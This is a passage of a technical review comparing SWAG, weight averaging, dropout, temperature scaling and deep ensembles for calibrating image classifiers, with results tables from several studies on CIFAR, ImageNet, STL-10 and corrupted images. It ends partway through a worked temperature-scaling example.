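Averaging doesn't guarantee lower confidence on strange inputs either. If all three networks had a logit of 5 on B, the average probability would still be 0.99. Averaging works only to the extent that the networks disagree when they are likely to be wrong. A higher dropout rate or SWAG learning rate generally increases disagreement, but on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. A deep ensemble has no such setting, so the amount of disagreement depends on how its members' separate training runs turn out.

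## The original SWAG experiments

Theory doesn't determine how wide SWAG's Gaussian should be, so the main argument for the method is its test results. NeurIPS (2019) accepted the SWAG paper largely for its thorough experiments and asked for a clearer statement that the method is an approximation.

Maddox and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. VGG-16 is a plain 16-layer convolutional network, PreResNet-164 is the 164-layer residual network discussed above, and WideResNet-28x10 is a residual network with fewer layers but many more channels per layer. The CIFAR results are averages over three runs. On ImageNet they used two larger networks, DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152, and the published results include no spread, which suggests one run of each. They averaged 30 predictions per image for both SWAG and dropout, and calculated ECE with 20 bins.

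Maddox and colleagues tuned SWAG's competitors more than SWAG. They chose the dropout rate and the temperature on 5,000 held-out images (from the test set for ImageNet). For SWAG on CIFAR, they reused the learning rates from the earlier SWA paper. A reviewer of the SWAG paper presumed that SWAG's learning rate also needed tuning on validation data. The reused rates did have to be chosen, but they can't have been chosen to improve SWAG's probabilities, because the SWA paper predates SWAG.

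### WideResNet on CIFAR-100

The wide network's results on CIFAR-100 show most clearly what each step adds. Dropout and temperature scaling both start from SWA here, so they already benefit from averaged weights.

| Method | NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.796 | 0.048 | 80.8% |
| SWA | 0.668 | 0.068 | 82.4% |
| SWA with dropout | 0.650 | 0.057 | 82.3% |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.613 | 0.022 | 82.4% |
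| SWAG | 0.608 | 0.011 | 82.2% |

SWAG's NLL is 0.188 lower than the single network's. About two thirds of that reduction (0.127) comes from averaging the weights, which SWA does without sampling. The remaining 0.061 comes from sampling networks around the average.

Averaging the weights raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but made calibration worse. If both networks were overconfident throughout, the ECE figures imply that average confidence rose more than twice as much as accuracy, from about 85.6% to 89.2%. Sampling barely changed accuracy but reduced ECE from 0.068 to 0.011.

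Temperature scaling lowered SWA's NLL by 0.055, about nine tenths of the reduction from sampling, with one pass per image instead of 30. SWAG's remaining lead of 0.006 is larger than the variation between the three runs, but the extra computation would be hard to justify for that lead alone. SWAG's lower ECE is a better reason to use it on this network.

### The other networks

| Dataset and network | NLL: single network | NLL: SWA | NLL: SWA with temperature scaling | NLL: SWAG | ECE: SWA with temperature scaling | ECE: SWAG |
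|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.329 | 0.262 | 0.248 | 0.202 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.181 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.731 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 0.948 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.608 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
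| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.821 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

SWAG has a lower NLL than temperature scaling in seven of the eight rows, but temperature scaling has the lower ECE in five, including both ImageNet networks. Two of those five ECE gaps are under 0.002, too small to mean much. The other three, on ResNet-152 and two of the CIFAR-100 networks, are about 0.01 or more, and the gap for PreResNet-164 is 0.04.

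In every row except the last, averaging the weights accounts for more than half of SWAG's improvement over the single network. On ImageNet, SWA and SWAG got ten more epochs of training than the downloaded networks they started from, so some of SWA's gain on DenseNet-161 may come from the extra training.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, temperature scaling achieves between 73% and 96% of the reduction in NLL that sampling does. On CIFAR-10 it achieves much less, and the reason isn't obvious. For VGG-16 it only reduced ECE from 0.041 to 0.037, although Guo and colleagues had used it to cut the calibration error of a CIFAR-100 network by more than 90%. The NLL also varied more than twice as much between runs after temperature scaling as before. A temperature fitted properly on 5,000 images should not produce these results, so SWAG's large lead over temperature scaling on that network may be partly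 due to a badly fitted temperature.

Newer networks may need less correction from either method. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested a Vision Transformer on ImageNet and measured an ECE of about 0.01 before any adjustment. Temperature scaling left its NLL at 0.71. An ensemble of three such networks lowered NLL to 0.65 and raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2%, but also raised ECE to 0.03. The benchmark did not include SWAG. If SWAG's sampling mostly corrects overconfidence, as the 2019 CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results suggest, it would have little to correct on this network.

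### Where sampling made things worse

For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, SWA had a lower NLL than SWAG (0.108 against 0.112) and slightly higher accuracy. Sampling weights did not change SWA's ECE of 0.009. A network with so little calibration error gains almost nothing from lowering its confidence, and randomly changing its weights can still make its predictions somewhat worse.

Maddox and colleagues also tested diagonal SWAG, which drops the low-rank part of the covariance and makes a smaller random change to the weights. It worked better on that network, with an NLL that matched SWA's and an ECE of 0.005.

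Diagonal SWAG also had a much better ECE than full SWAG for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 (0.024 against 0.059), but full SWAG had the better NLL (0.660 against 0.684). Full SWAG may have had the worse ECE because it lowered confidence too far. If SWA's ECE of 0.070 on this network came from overconfidence, diagonal SWAG may have removed most of it, and full SWAG may have made the network underconfident by about six percentage points. The published ECE values don't show whether a network was overconfident or underconfident, so they can't confirm this.

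Dropout helped SWA a little on most networks, and on CIFAR-10 it beat SWAG with one of them, WideResNet, where its NLL was 0.109. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) reports a similar result with different code. Its small residual network had an NLL on CIFAR-10 of 0.230 with dropout and 0.251 with SWAG. The ECEs were nearly equal, at 0.010 and 0.009 respectively, and dropout was half a point more accurate. SWAG therefore beat dropout on most of the networks tested in 2019, but it doesn't do so on every network.

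### Why not average the checkpoints?

A simpler method than SWAG averages the checkpoints' predictions without fitting a Gaussian. A reviewer of the paper by Maddox and colleagues called the lack of a comparison with this method a glaring omission, and the published version includes one.

| Network | Dataset | NLL: averaged checkpoints | NLL: SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
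| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.948 |
| PreResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 0.131 | 0.123 |
| PreResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.186 | 0.112 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.766 | 0.608 |

Averaging the checkpoints does better than SWAG on VGG-16 but clearly worse on the wide network, where on CIFAR-10 it is even worse than the single network (0.129). So fitting the Gaussian helps on the two residual networks, but nobody has a good explanation for why it doesn't help on VGG-16. The reviewer had guessed that fitting a Gaussian adds some bias while reducing variance, but after seeing the new results still had no clear intuition about when SWAG would do better.

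### From CIFAR-10 to STL-10

Up to this point, the test images came from the same source as the training images. To test performance under dataset shift, Maddox and colleagues evaluated the CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, a dataset with nearly the same classes but a different distribution of images. They kept the temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10.

The wide network's results, with its CIFAR-10 scores for comparison, were:

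| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | STL-10 NLL | STL-10 ECE | STL-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 0.017 | 1.131 | 0.156 | 76.8% |
| SWA | 0.108 | 0.009 | 1.005 | 0.141 | 77.5% |
| SWA with dropout | 0.109 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.142 | 76.9% |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.971 | 0.137 | 77.5% |
| SWAG | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.871 | 0.102 | 77.1% |

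The STL-10 results are better evidence for sampling than any of the CIFAR results. On CIFAR-10, SWAG and temperature scaling were about equally well calibrated, and temperature scaling had the lower NLL. On STL-10, SWAG's NLL was lower by 0.1 and its ECE by more than three points, though its accuracy was also slightly lower. A uniform cut in confidence can't explain this difference, because it would have shown up on CIFAR-10 as well. The sampled networks must have disagreed more on the STL-10 images.

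SWAG also had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on the other two networks, with 0.111 against 0.165 for PreResNet-164 and 0.146 against 0.209 for VGG-16. On VGG-16, temperature scaling made SWA's NLL slightly worse.

SWAG was still badly calibrated on STL-10. Its ECE of 0.102 was more than ten times its ECE with the same network on CIFAR-10, so a user who relied on the CIFAR-10 calibration would trust the STL-10 predictions far too much.

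Part of this error comes from mismatched classes rather than the change of image source. STL-10 has a monkey class where CIFAR-10 has frogs, but Maddox and colleagues scored all ten STL-10 classes. The network has no output for "monkey", and computing the NLL requires a probability for the true label, so the scoring presumably paired monkeys with the unused frog class. Monkeys make up a tenth of the test images, and nearly all the predictions for them will count as mistakes. If the network's average confidence on them is 0.7, they add about 0.07 to the gap between confidence and accuracy.

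The monkey images also make SWAG's lead harder to interpret, because a method that is less confident about them gets a better score here even if it handles familiar classes no better. Maddox and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs separately, by holding out five classes. Scores for the nine shared classes alone would have separated that ability from performance on familiar classes. The figures for the wide network and PreResNet-164 are also reported without a spread, so they probably come from one run each. Still, SWAG led on all three architectures, by margins much too large for rounding or binning to explain.

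There was no deep ensemble in the STL-10 test. The original paper therefore contains no evidence about how SWAG compares with ensembles under shift.

### The comparison with deep ensembles

The paper's only comparison of SWAG with deep ensembles used PreResNet-164 on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test images. The last column below is based on an assumed 30 samples from each SWAG model, the usual number.

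| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Training runs | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 78.5% | 0.947 | 1 | 1 |
| SWA | 80.2% | 0.737 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 79.9% | 0.660 | 1 | 30 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 82.1% | 0.692 | 3 | 3 |
| Ensemble of five networks | not given | 0.648 | 5 | 5 |
| Ensemble of three SWAGs | not given | 0.618 | 3 | 90 |

One SWAG run had a better NLL than an ensemble of three ordinary networks and a slightly worse NLL than an ensemble of five. That is an impressive result for a user who is short of training time and cares about NLL. But the ensemble of three was 2.2 points more accurate than SWAG, which is a poor result for a user who cares about accuracy.

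Maddox and colleagues say the ensemble had higher accuracy but a worse NLL because SWAG is much better calibrated. The results do suggest this, but they report no ECE for any ensemble, and SWAG's ECE of 0.059 on this network was its worst on any of the ordinary test sets. The ensemble's temperature had also not been adjusted, which might have improved its NLL.

The comparison also combines the effects of weight averaging and sampling. SWAG starts from averaged weights, which had already cut NLL on this network from 0.947 to 0.737 before any sampling, while the ensemble's members were ordinary networks. Averaging weights takes almost no extra computation, so an ensemble of SWA networks would have been a fairer baseline for both SWAG and the ensemble of three SWAGs. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the drop from 0.692 to 0.618 comes from sampling and how much from better members.

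Another reviewer of Maddox and colleagues wanted a comparison using equal computation at test time and expected ensembles to win it. Judging by the published results, the reviewer was probably right, at least when only a few forward passes are allowed. On the wide network, SWAG needed about three samples to match SWA's NLL. If the same holds for PreResNet-164, SWAG would have an NLL of around 0.737 with three passes, compared with 0.692 for the ensemble. Maddox and colleagues concede that ensembles often do somewhat better, but with several times as much computation for training.

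The ranking by NLL comes from one architecture and one dataset, and the ensembles have no reported spread. The gap between SWAG and the five-network ensemble is only 0.012, while the NLL of single networks varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.019. An ensemble should vary less than its members, but establishing so small a difference would still require several ensembles. The gap between SWAG and the three-network ensemble is nearly three times as large and more likely to appear again if the same experiment is repeated.

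It is less clear whether this would hold for another network, because the effect of SWAG's sampling varied widely across the CIFAR results. Sampling lowered NLL by 0.330 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 but raised it by 0.005 for WideResNet on CIFAR-10. SWAG could therefore match five ordinary networks in one setting and fewer than two in another.

Such rankings can be unstable on small regression tasks, where the network predicts a number. Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with a single network on six of these tasks, using 20 random splits of each dataset. The differences in average log-likelihood were all smaller than the standard deviation across splits. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) retrained each method on 50 random training sets of each size and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for numerical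 predictions. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout was almost certainly better than a deep ensemble with 50 training examples and almost certainly worse with 200.

SWAG's results changed the most with training set size. On synthetic data with 30 training examples, its average score was 1.40, against 0.22 for the ensemble (lower is better), even though Zhan and colleagues left out the runs in which it failed to converge. With 500 examples, SWAG scored 0.175 and the ensemble 0.170. The networks and datasets were tiny, whereas CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so SWAG's failures at 30 examples are weak evidence about its performance with PreResNet-164. The reversals between dropout and ensembles are more relevant because they happened with the architecture held fixed.

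## Comparing the methods after tuning each one's temperature

In 2019, Maddox's group compared one SWAG run with small ensembles on CIFAR-100 without tuning any method's temperature. A year later, Ashukha and colleagues argued that skipping this step can change which method performs best. They repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with every method, including ensembles, at its best temperature. SWAG still clearly outperformed a single network, but it did worse than deep ensembles on every network tested when both made five or more predictions per image.

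### Why an untuned likelihood can mislead

A network's NLL depends partly on how confident the network is when training stops, and a user can correct that confidence in seconds by tuning the temperature. The network in the worked calibration example has an NLL of 0.542 as trained and 0.508 at its best temperature. A second method with an NLL of 0.530 and an already ideal temperature would score better than this network before tuning but worse after it.

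This happens with real networks too. Test-time augmentation, which shows each member of an ensemble a different random crop of the image, lowered the log-likelihood of deep ensembles on ImageNet. Ashukha and colleagues found that this was mainly because the temperature, almost ideal without the crops, was no longer right with them. After tuning, augmentation improved the NLL of a 50-network ensemble from 0.788 to 0.739, and the error rate fell from 20.6% to 19.4%.

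Later theory supports tuning each method's temperature before comparing them. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that temperature scaling doesn't change refinement error in two-class problems, so any gain in log loss comes only from calibration. Berta and colleagues use the loss after temperature scaling as a practical estimate of refinement error. A tuned comparison therefore mostly measures how well each method separates the classes, along with any miscalibration that a single temperature can't fix.

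The main objection to Ashukha's rule of tuning each method's temperature before comparing them is that tuned scores don't show which method gives trustworthy probabilities without adjustment. Tuning also requires validation data, which removes SWAG's claimed advantage of not needing any, and a temperature fitted on the original data can fail under dataset shift. The rule still seems right for ordinary test data, where tuning takes almost no computation.

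### The calibrated log-likelihood

The calibrated log-likelihood is the average log-likelihood at the best temperature:

$$\mathrm{CLL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{T^*}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_{T^*}$ is the method's prediction at temperature $T^*$. Fitting $T^*$ on the same images used for scoring would make every method look slightly better than it is. CIFAR has no separate validation set, and networks trained with some images held back would not be comparable with those trained on the full set.

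Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set randomly into halves, fit the temperature on one half and evaluate on the other, then swap the halves. They do this for five random splits and average the results, because a single split adds noise.

They don't give a corresponding ranking by calibration error. They tried a variant of ECE that checks the probabilities of all classes and puts equal numbers of them in each bin, but the order of the methods changed with the number of bins and with the threshold below which probabilities were ignored. Their results therefore don't show which method is best calibrated after tuning.

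### The deep ensemble equivalent

A gain of 0.02 in log-likelihood may be large on one dataset and trivial on another. To get a common scale, Ashukha and colleagues ask how many independently trained networks would be needed for the same score. For a method m that averages k predictions, the deep ensemble equivalent is

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

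Ensembles contain whole numbers of networks, so the values in between come from straight lines drawn between the measured scores. In an invented example, an ensemble of two networks scores −0.70 and an ensemble of three scores −0.66. A method that scores −0.68 is halfway between them, so it matches an ensemble of 2.5 networks.

No method can score below 1 by this definition, so one that is worse than a single network also gets 1.0. *Fast Ensembling with Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge* (2024) uses a version that extends the line below 1, which makes such failures visible.

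Large equivalents are also imprecise, because each extra network lowers the NLL less than the one before. For the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, ensembles of 10 and 100 networks have tuned NLLs of 0.095 and 0.090, a difference of 0.005. SWAG's equivalents are all 6 or lower, where a small difference in NLL changes them less.

### Four groups of methods

Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on each of the two CIFAR datasets, 1,024 in all. Three of the architectures were those Maddox's group had used, and the fourth was PreResNet-110, a shallower version of PreResNet-164. They also trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, each taking about five and a half days on one graphics processor.

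Besides deep ensembles, SWAG and dropout, they tested five other methods:

- Snapshot ensembles repeatedly raise the learning rate and lower it to near zero, saving the weights at the end of each cycle.
- Cyclical SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) uses similar cycles, adds noise to the gradients and saves three sets of weights per cycle.
- Fast geometric ensembling starts from a mostly trained network and uses much shorter cycles, of two or four epochs.
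- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained network, using the curvature of the loss.
- Variational inference learns a mean and a variance for every weight during training.

The table gives each method's equivalent averaged over the architectures. For a deep ensemble, this is by definition the number of networks, here 5 or 100. Dropout's averages cover only VGG-16 and the wide network.

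| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 samples | CIFAR-10, 100 samples | CIFAR-100, 5 samples | CIFAR-100, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensembles | 1.5 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 14.8 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 1.2 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 18.1 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 1.6 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| SWAG | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Variational inference | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
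| Dropout | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Deep ensembles rank first. With 100 samples, snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD come next, followed by SWAG and fast geometric ensembling, with dropout, Laplace and variational inference last. The snapshot ensembles' score of 45.9 is high largely because of the wide network, where they reached the maximum of 100. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's members were undertrained on that network.

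With only five samples, SWAG is ahead of both cyclical methods on both datasets. They overtake it with more samples because they keep improving while SWAG levels off. Going from 50 samples to 100 never raised SWAG's equivalent by more than 0.7, and usually raised it by 0.3 or less.

Ashukha argues that this is because the cyclical methods visit several basins, whereas SWAG stays in one. Gillis and Trappenberg say instead that snapshot ensembles typically stay within a single basin because all the snapshots come from one training run. The near-linear growth on CIFAR-10 fits Ashukha's explanation better, at least for cycles as long as the 40 epochs used here.

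### SWAG's and dropout's scores

These are the tuned NLLs from Ashukha and colleagues, with the deep ensemble equivalent in brackets:

| Dataset and network | Single network | Dropout, 100 samples | SWAG, 5 | SWAG, 10 | SWAG, 100 | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.223 | 0.223 (1.1) | 0.182 (2.2) | 0.171 (2.9) | 0.160 (4.6) | 0.158 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | 0.150 | not tested | 0.143 (1.3) | 0.139 (1.5) | 0.131 (2.0) | 0.117 |
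| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.144 | not tested | 0.130 (1.8) | 0.128 (1.9) | 0.121 (2.7) | 0.113 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.124 | 0.117 (1.4) | 0.111 (1.8) | 0.105 (2.5) | 0.101 (3.3) | 0.097 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.087 | 1.084 (1.1) | 0.931 (2.3) | 0.879 (3.4) | 0.826 (5.9) | 0.840 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 0.848 | not tested | 0.781 (1.7) | 0.745 (2.2) | 0.701 (3.6) | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.817 | not tested | 0.719 (2.1) | 0.700 (2.6) | 0.667 (3.8) | 0.647 |
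| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.797 | 0.751 (1.5) | 0.653 (3.2) | 0.634 (4.2) | 0.614 (6.0) | 0.623 |

With 100 samples, SWAG achieves a better likelihood than an ensemble of five networks in two of the eight rows, VGG-16 and WideResNet on CIFAR-100. The ensemble is still more accurate in both rows. On WideResNet, its error rate is 16.6%, compared with 17.1% for SWAG. "Worth six networks" therefore applies to likelihood, and a user who cares about accuracy would get less.

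Dropout is almost no better than a single network with a good temperature on VGG-16. It does help the wide network, but that network trained for 400 epochs with dropout and 300 without, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

### How much of SWAG's lead survives

The gaps between single networks and the Bayesian methods shrink after tuning. Ashukha and colleagues report that on the residual networks a tuned single network usually matches dropout, Laplace and variational inference. They are right not to include SWAG in that list, since its tuned NLL with 100 samples is 13% to 28% below the single network's in every row above.

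Comparing these results with the untuned ones from Maddox and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much tuning reduces SWAG's advantage over a single network. The figures give that advantage in NLL.

| Dataset and network | Lead without tuning (Maddox) | Lead with tuning (Ashukha) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.127 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.017 | 0.023 |
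| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.783 | 0.261 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.287 | 0.150 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.188 | 0.183 |

Between a third and a half of SWAG's lead remains on VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, and all or nearly all of it remains on the wide network. The wide-network result probably overstates SWAG's lead, because the two groups trained their networks differently and Ashukha's tuned single network is no better on CIFAR-100 than Maddox's untuned one (0.797 against 0.796). Tuning Maddox's own network would presumably have narrowed the gap.

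SWAG's standing against ensembles changes less after tuning. On PreResNet-164 and CIFAR-100, interpolating between Maddox's untuned ensembles of three and five networks suggests that one SWAG run matches an ensemble of no more than about 4.5 networks. With tuning, the equivalent is 3.8. The ensemble of five scored 0.648 untuned in one paper and 0.647 tuned in the other, while the single network scored 0.947 and 0.817. If the two sets of networks are at all comparable, tuning helps the single network much more than the ensemble, which barely improves.

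A larger gap in the evidence is that Ashukha's group left out plain SWA. A single sample from SWAG scored worse than an ordinary network in seven of the eight rows, so sampling hurts the score and averaging has to make up the difference. SWA avoids this problem because it uses the mean of the weights. With a tuned temperature, Maddox's SWA network had an NLL of 0.613 on CIFAR-100 with the wide architecture. On Ashukha's scale, that matches an ensemble of about six networks, but SWA needs only one prediction per image. On PreResNet-164 it scored 0.677, which matches an ensemble of more than three. This comparison combines results from two papers, so it deserves some suspicion, but it fits the 2019 results and makes a tuned SWA network the most important baseline for SWAG to beat.

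Test-time augmentation is another strong baseline. Averaging the predictions of one ordinary PreResNet-110 over 100 random crops and flips gave a score of 0.131 on CIFAR-10, the same as SWAG's. On CIFAR-100, augmentation did much worse, scoring 0.738 against SWAG's 0.614 on the wide network.

### Training time, ImageNet and shifted data

The main plots compare methods by the number of predictions per image and leave out training time. Ashukha and colleagues defend this by saying that faster training methods would make any comparison of training time obsolete, but it hides SWAG's main advantage. On PreResNet-164 and CIFAR-100, collecting 100 snapshots at 40 epochs each takes 4,000 epochs, enough to train 13 ordinary networks, and the result is equivalent to a deep ensemble of 6.3 networks. Cyclical SGLD takes about 1,700 epochs, or between five and six ordinary runs, and is equivalent to 13.3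 networks. SWAG is equivalent to 3.8 networks after roughly one run, which is the best result per epoch of training among the three.

In an appendix that plots training computation, the snapshot and cyclical methods and fast geometric ensembling typically match deep ensembles with two to five times fewer epochs. But they need up to 25 times as much computation at prediction time, and a poor choice of learning rate or cycle length can eliminate the saving in training.

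The study's ImageNet results don't include SWAG or dropout. Fast geometric ensembling, the method in the study closest to SWAG, matched a deep ensemble of only 1.5 networks on ImageNet with 50 samples, compared with an average of about 5 networks on CIFAR-100. SWAG might have dropped as much, since in 2019 it barely beat a temperature-scaled SWA network on ImageNet.

The study also uses no shifted data and omits MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov tested against deep ensembles on corrupted images in the same year.

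### Later comparisons

Work from 2026 mostly finds the same ranking among the methods it also tests. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), which did not test SWAG, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found deep ensembles best on both accuracy and calibration, with dropout somewhat better than a single network. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tested SWAG on SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment. The deep ensemble was stronger on the main predictive scores, but SWAG was competitive on some measures of calibration.

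One result, however, favors dropout over an ensemble on calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares the two on predicting the outcome of simulated car-bumper crashes, a small task with one component and two design variables. The ensemble of ten had the smaller error (2.89% against 4.50%) but was badly overconfident, while dropout with learned rates gave ranges wide enough to cover the true values. The paper suggests recalibration only as future work, so this is the kind of untuned comparison Ashukha's group warned about. Since the ensemble was more accurate, widening its ranges might well have put it ahead.

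The closest later test of SWAG is *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), in which Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues trained each model 30 times on four datasets covering images, text and molecules, and tuned SWAG's learning rate on validation data. They then built ensembles of ordinary networks, SWA networks and SWAG models (the last is the same idea as MultiSWAG). The table shows average ranks among five methods, where 1 is best.

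| Ensemble members | Log-likelihood: ordinary | Log-likelihood: SWA | Log-likelihood: SWAG | ECE: ordinary | ECE: SWA | ECE: SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

With one training run, SWAG is clearly the best of the three. With ten or more members, ordinary ensembles do best, and adding SWAG's sampling to each member seems to hurt. These results are consistent with Ashukha's ranking, because each row compares the methods at the same number of training runs, but they cast doubt on the idea that the benefits of SWAG and ensembling simply add together.

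Temperature may explain part of the reversal. Jordahn and colleagues rank methods by ordinary log-likelihood. With ten members, ordinary ensembles and SWAG have almost the same accuracy rank (3.0 and 3.1), but SWAG's ECE rank is much worse. Averaging ten networks and also sampling around each one could easily lower confidence too far, which a temperature below 1 would correct. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) found that temperature scaling, ensembling and SWA can each reverse which of two models looks better, and recommends combining all three when several training runs are feasible.

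## Results on artificially corrupted data

Ashukha's and Jordahn's groups tested on data from the same source as the training data. Corrupted images are a harder test, especially for temperature scaling. The standard benchmark for this kind of shift is the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, in which ensembles outperformed dropout and temperature scaling, but it did not include SWAG. The evidence on SWAG comes mainly from two smaller experiments, published in 2020 and 2021.

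### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They tested each network on 80 corrupted copies of its test set, made by applying 16 distortions at five strengths each. The distortions include noise, blur, fog and heavy image compression.

The main comparison is between a single network with and without temperature scaling, dropout with 128 passes per image, and an ensemble of ten networks. On CIFAR-10, an automated search chose the learning rate, batch size and dropout rate that gave the best log-likelihood on 10,000 held-out training images. Neither the training nor the tuning used corrupted images. The ImageNet models were not tuned with such a search, which may have hurt dropout's results in particular.

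These are the median scores over the 80 corrupted copies:

| Dataset and score | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 3.046 | 2.446 |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
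| ImageNet, ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |

In the published tables, the labels for the 25th and 75th percentiles of the CIFAR-10 NLL appear to be swapped, since the "25th" is the larger number for every method. This doesn't affect the medians. The Brier scores also can't follow the paper's formula, which divides by the number of classes and so can't exceed 0.2 on CIFAR-10. They must be plain sums over the classes.

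The ensemble has the best NLL and Brier score on both datasets, partly because it classifies the corrupted images most accurately. Dropout's lead in median ECE on CIFAR-10 is only 0.003, which is too small to mean much.

On ImageNet, dropout's ECE is less than half the single network's, but its NLL and Brier score are worse. Presumably dropout improved calibration but made the network worse at distinguishing the classes. Temperature scaling had a better NLL and Brier score than dropout on ImageNet, although Ovadia and colleagues say that dropout consistently did better on the image data. Their claim does hold for median ECE. Applying dropout only before the last layer gave a better ImageNet NLL (2.858) than full dropout, but a worse ECE (0.071).

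The medians do not show how much the comparison depends on the severity of the corruption. ECE values above the 75th percentile come mostly from strongly corrupted copies.

| ECE | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25th percentile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, 25th percentile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
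| ImageNet, 75th percentile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

At the 25th percentile, dropout is slightly better calibrated than the ensemble on both datasets, and temperature scaling is too on CIFAR-10. Averaging ten networks may have lowered confidence a little too far for mildly corrupted images, though ECE alone isn't enough to confirm this. At the 75th percentile, the ensemble is much better calibrated, with an ECE about two thirds of dropout's on CIFAR-10 and half of dropout's on ImageNet.

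On blurred images, the ensemble and dropout were more accurate than the other methods at high confidence, so the same confidence cutoff let fewer mistakes through.

### Why a fitted temperature stops working

Temperature scaling helped in both image tests, but it removed a smaller share of the calibration error as corruption grew. On ImageNet, it reduced the 25th percentile of ECE by 46%, the median by 29% and the 75th percentile by 21%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the 25th percentile and the median by 61%, but the 75th percentile by only 38%. The ensemble reduced the 75th percentile by 62% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet.

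An invented two-class example shows why. Suppose the two logits differ by 4 on every clean image, which gives a confidence of 0.98, and the network is right 90% of the time. A temperature of 1.82 lowers confidence to 0.90. Corruption then reduces accuracy to 60% but the logit gap only to 3.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.82 | Confidence at T = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
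| Clean | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
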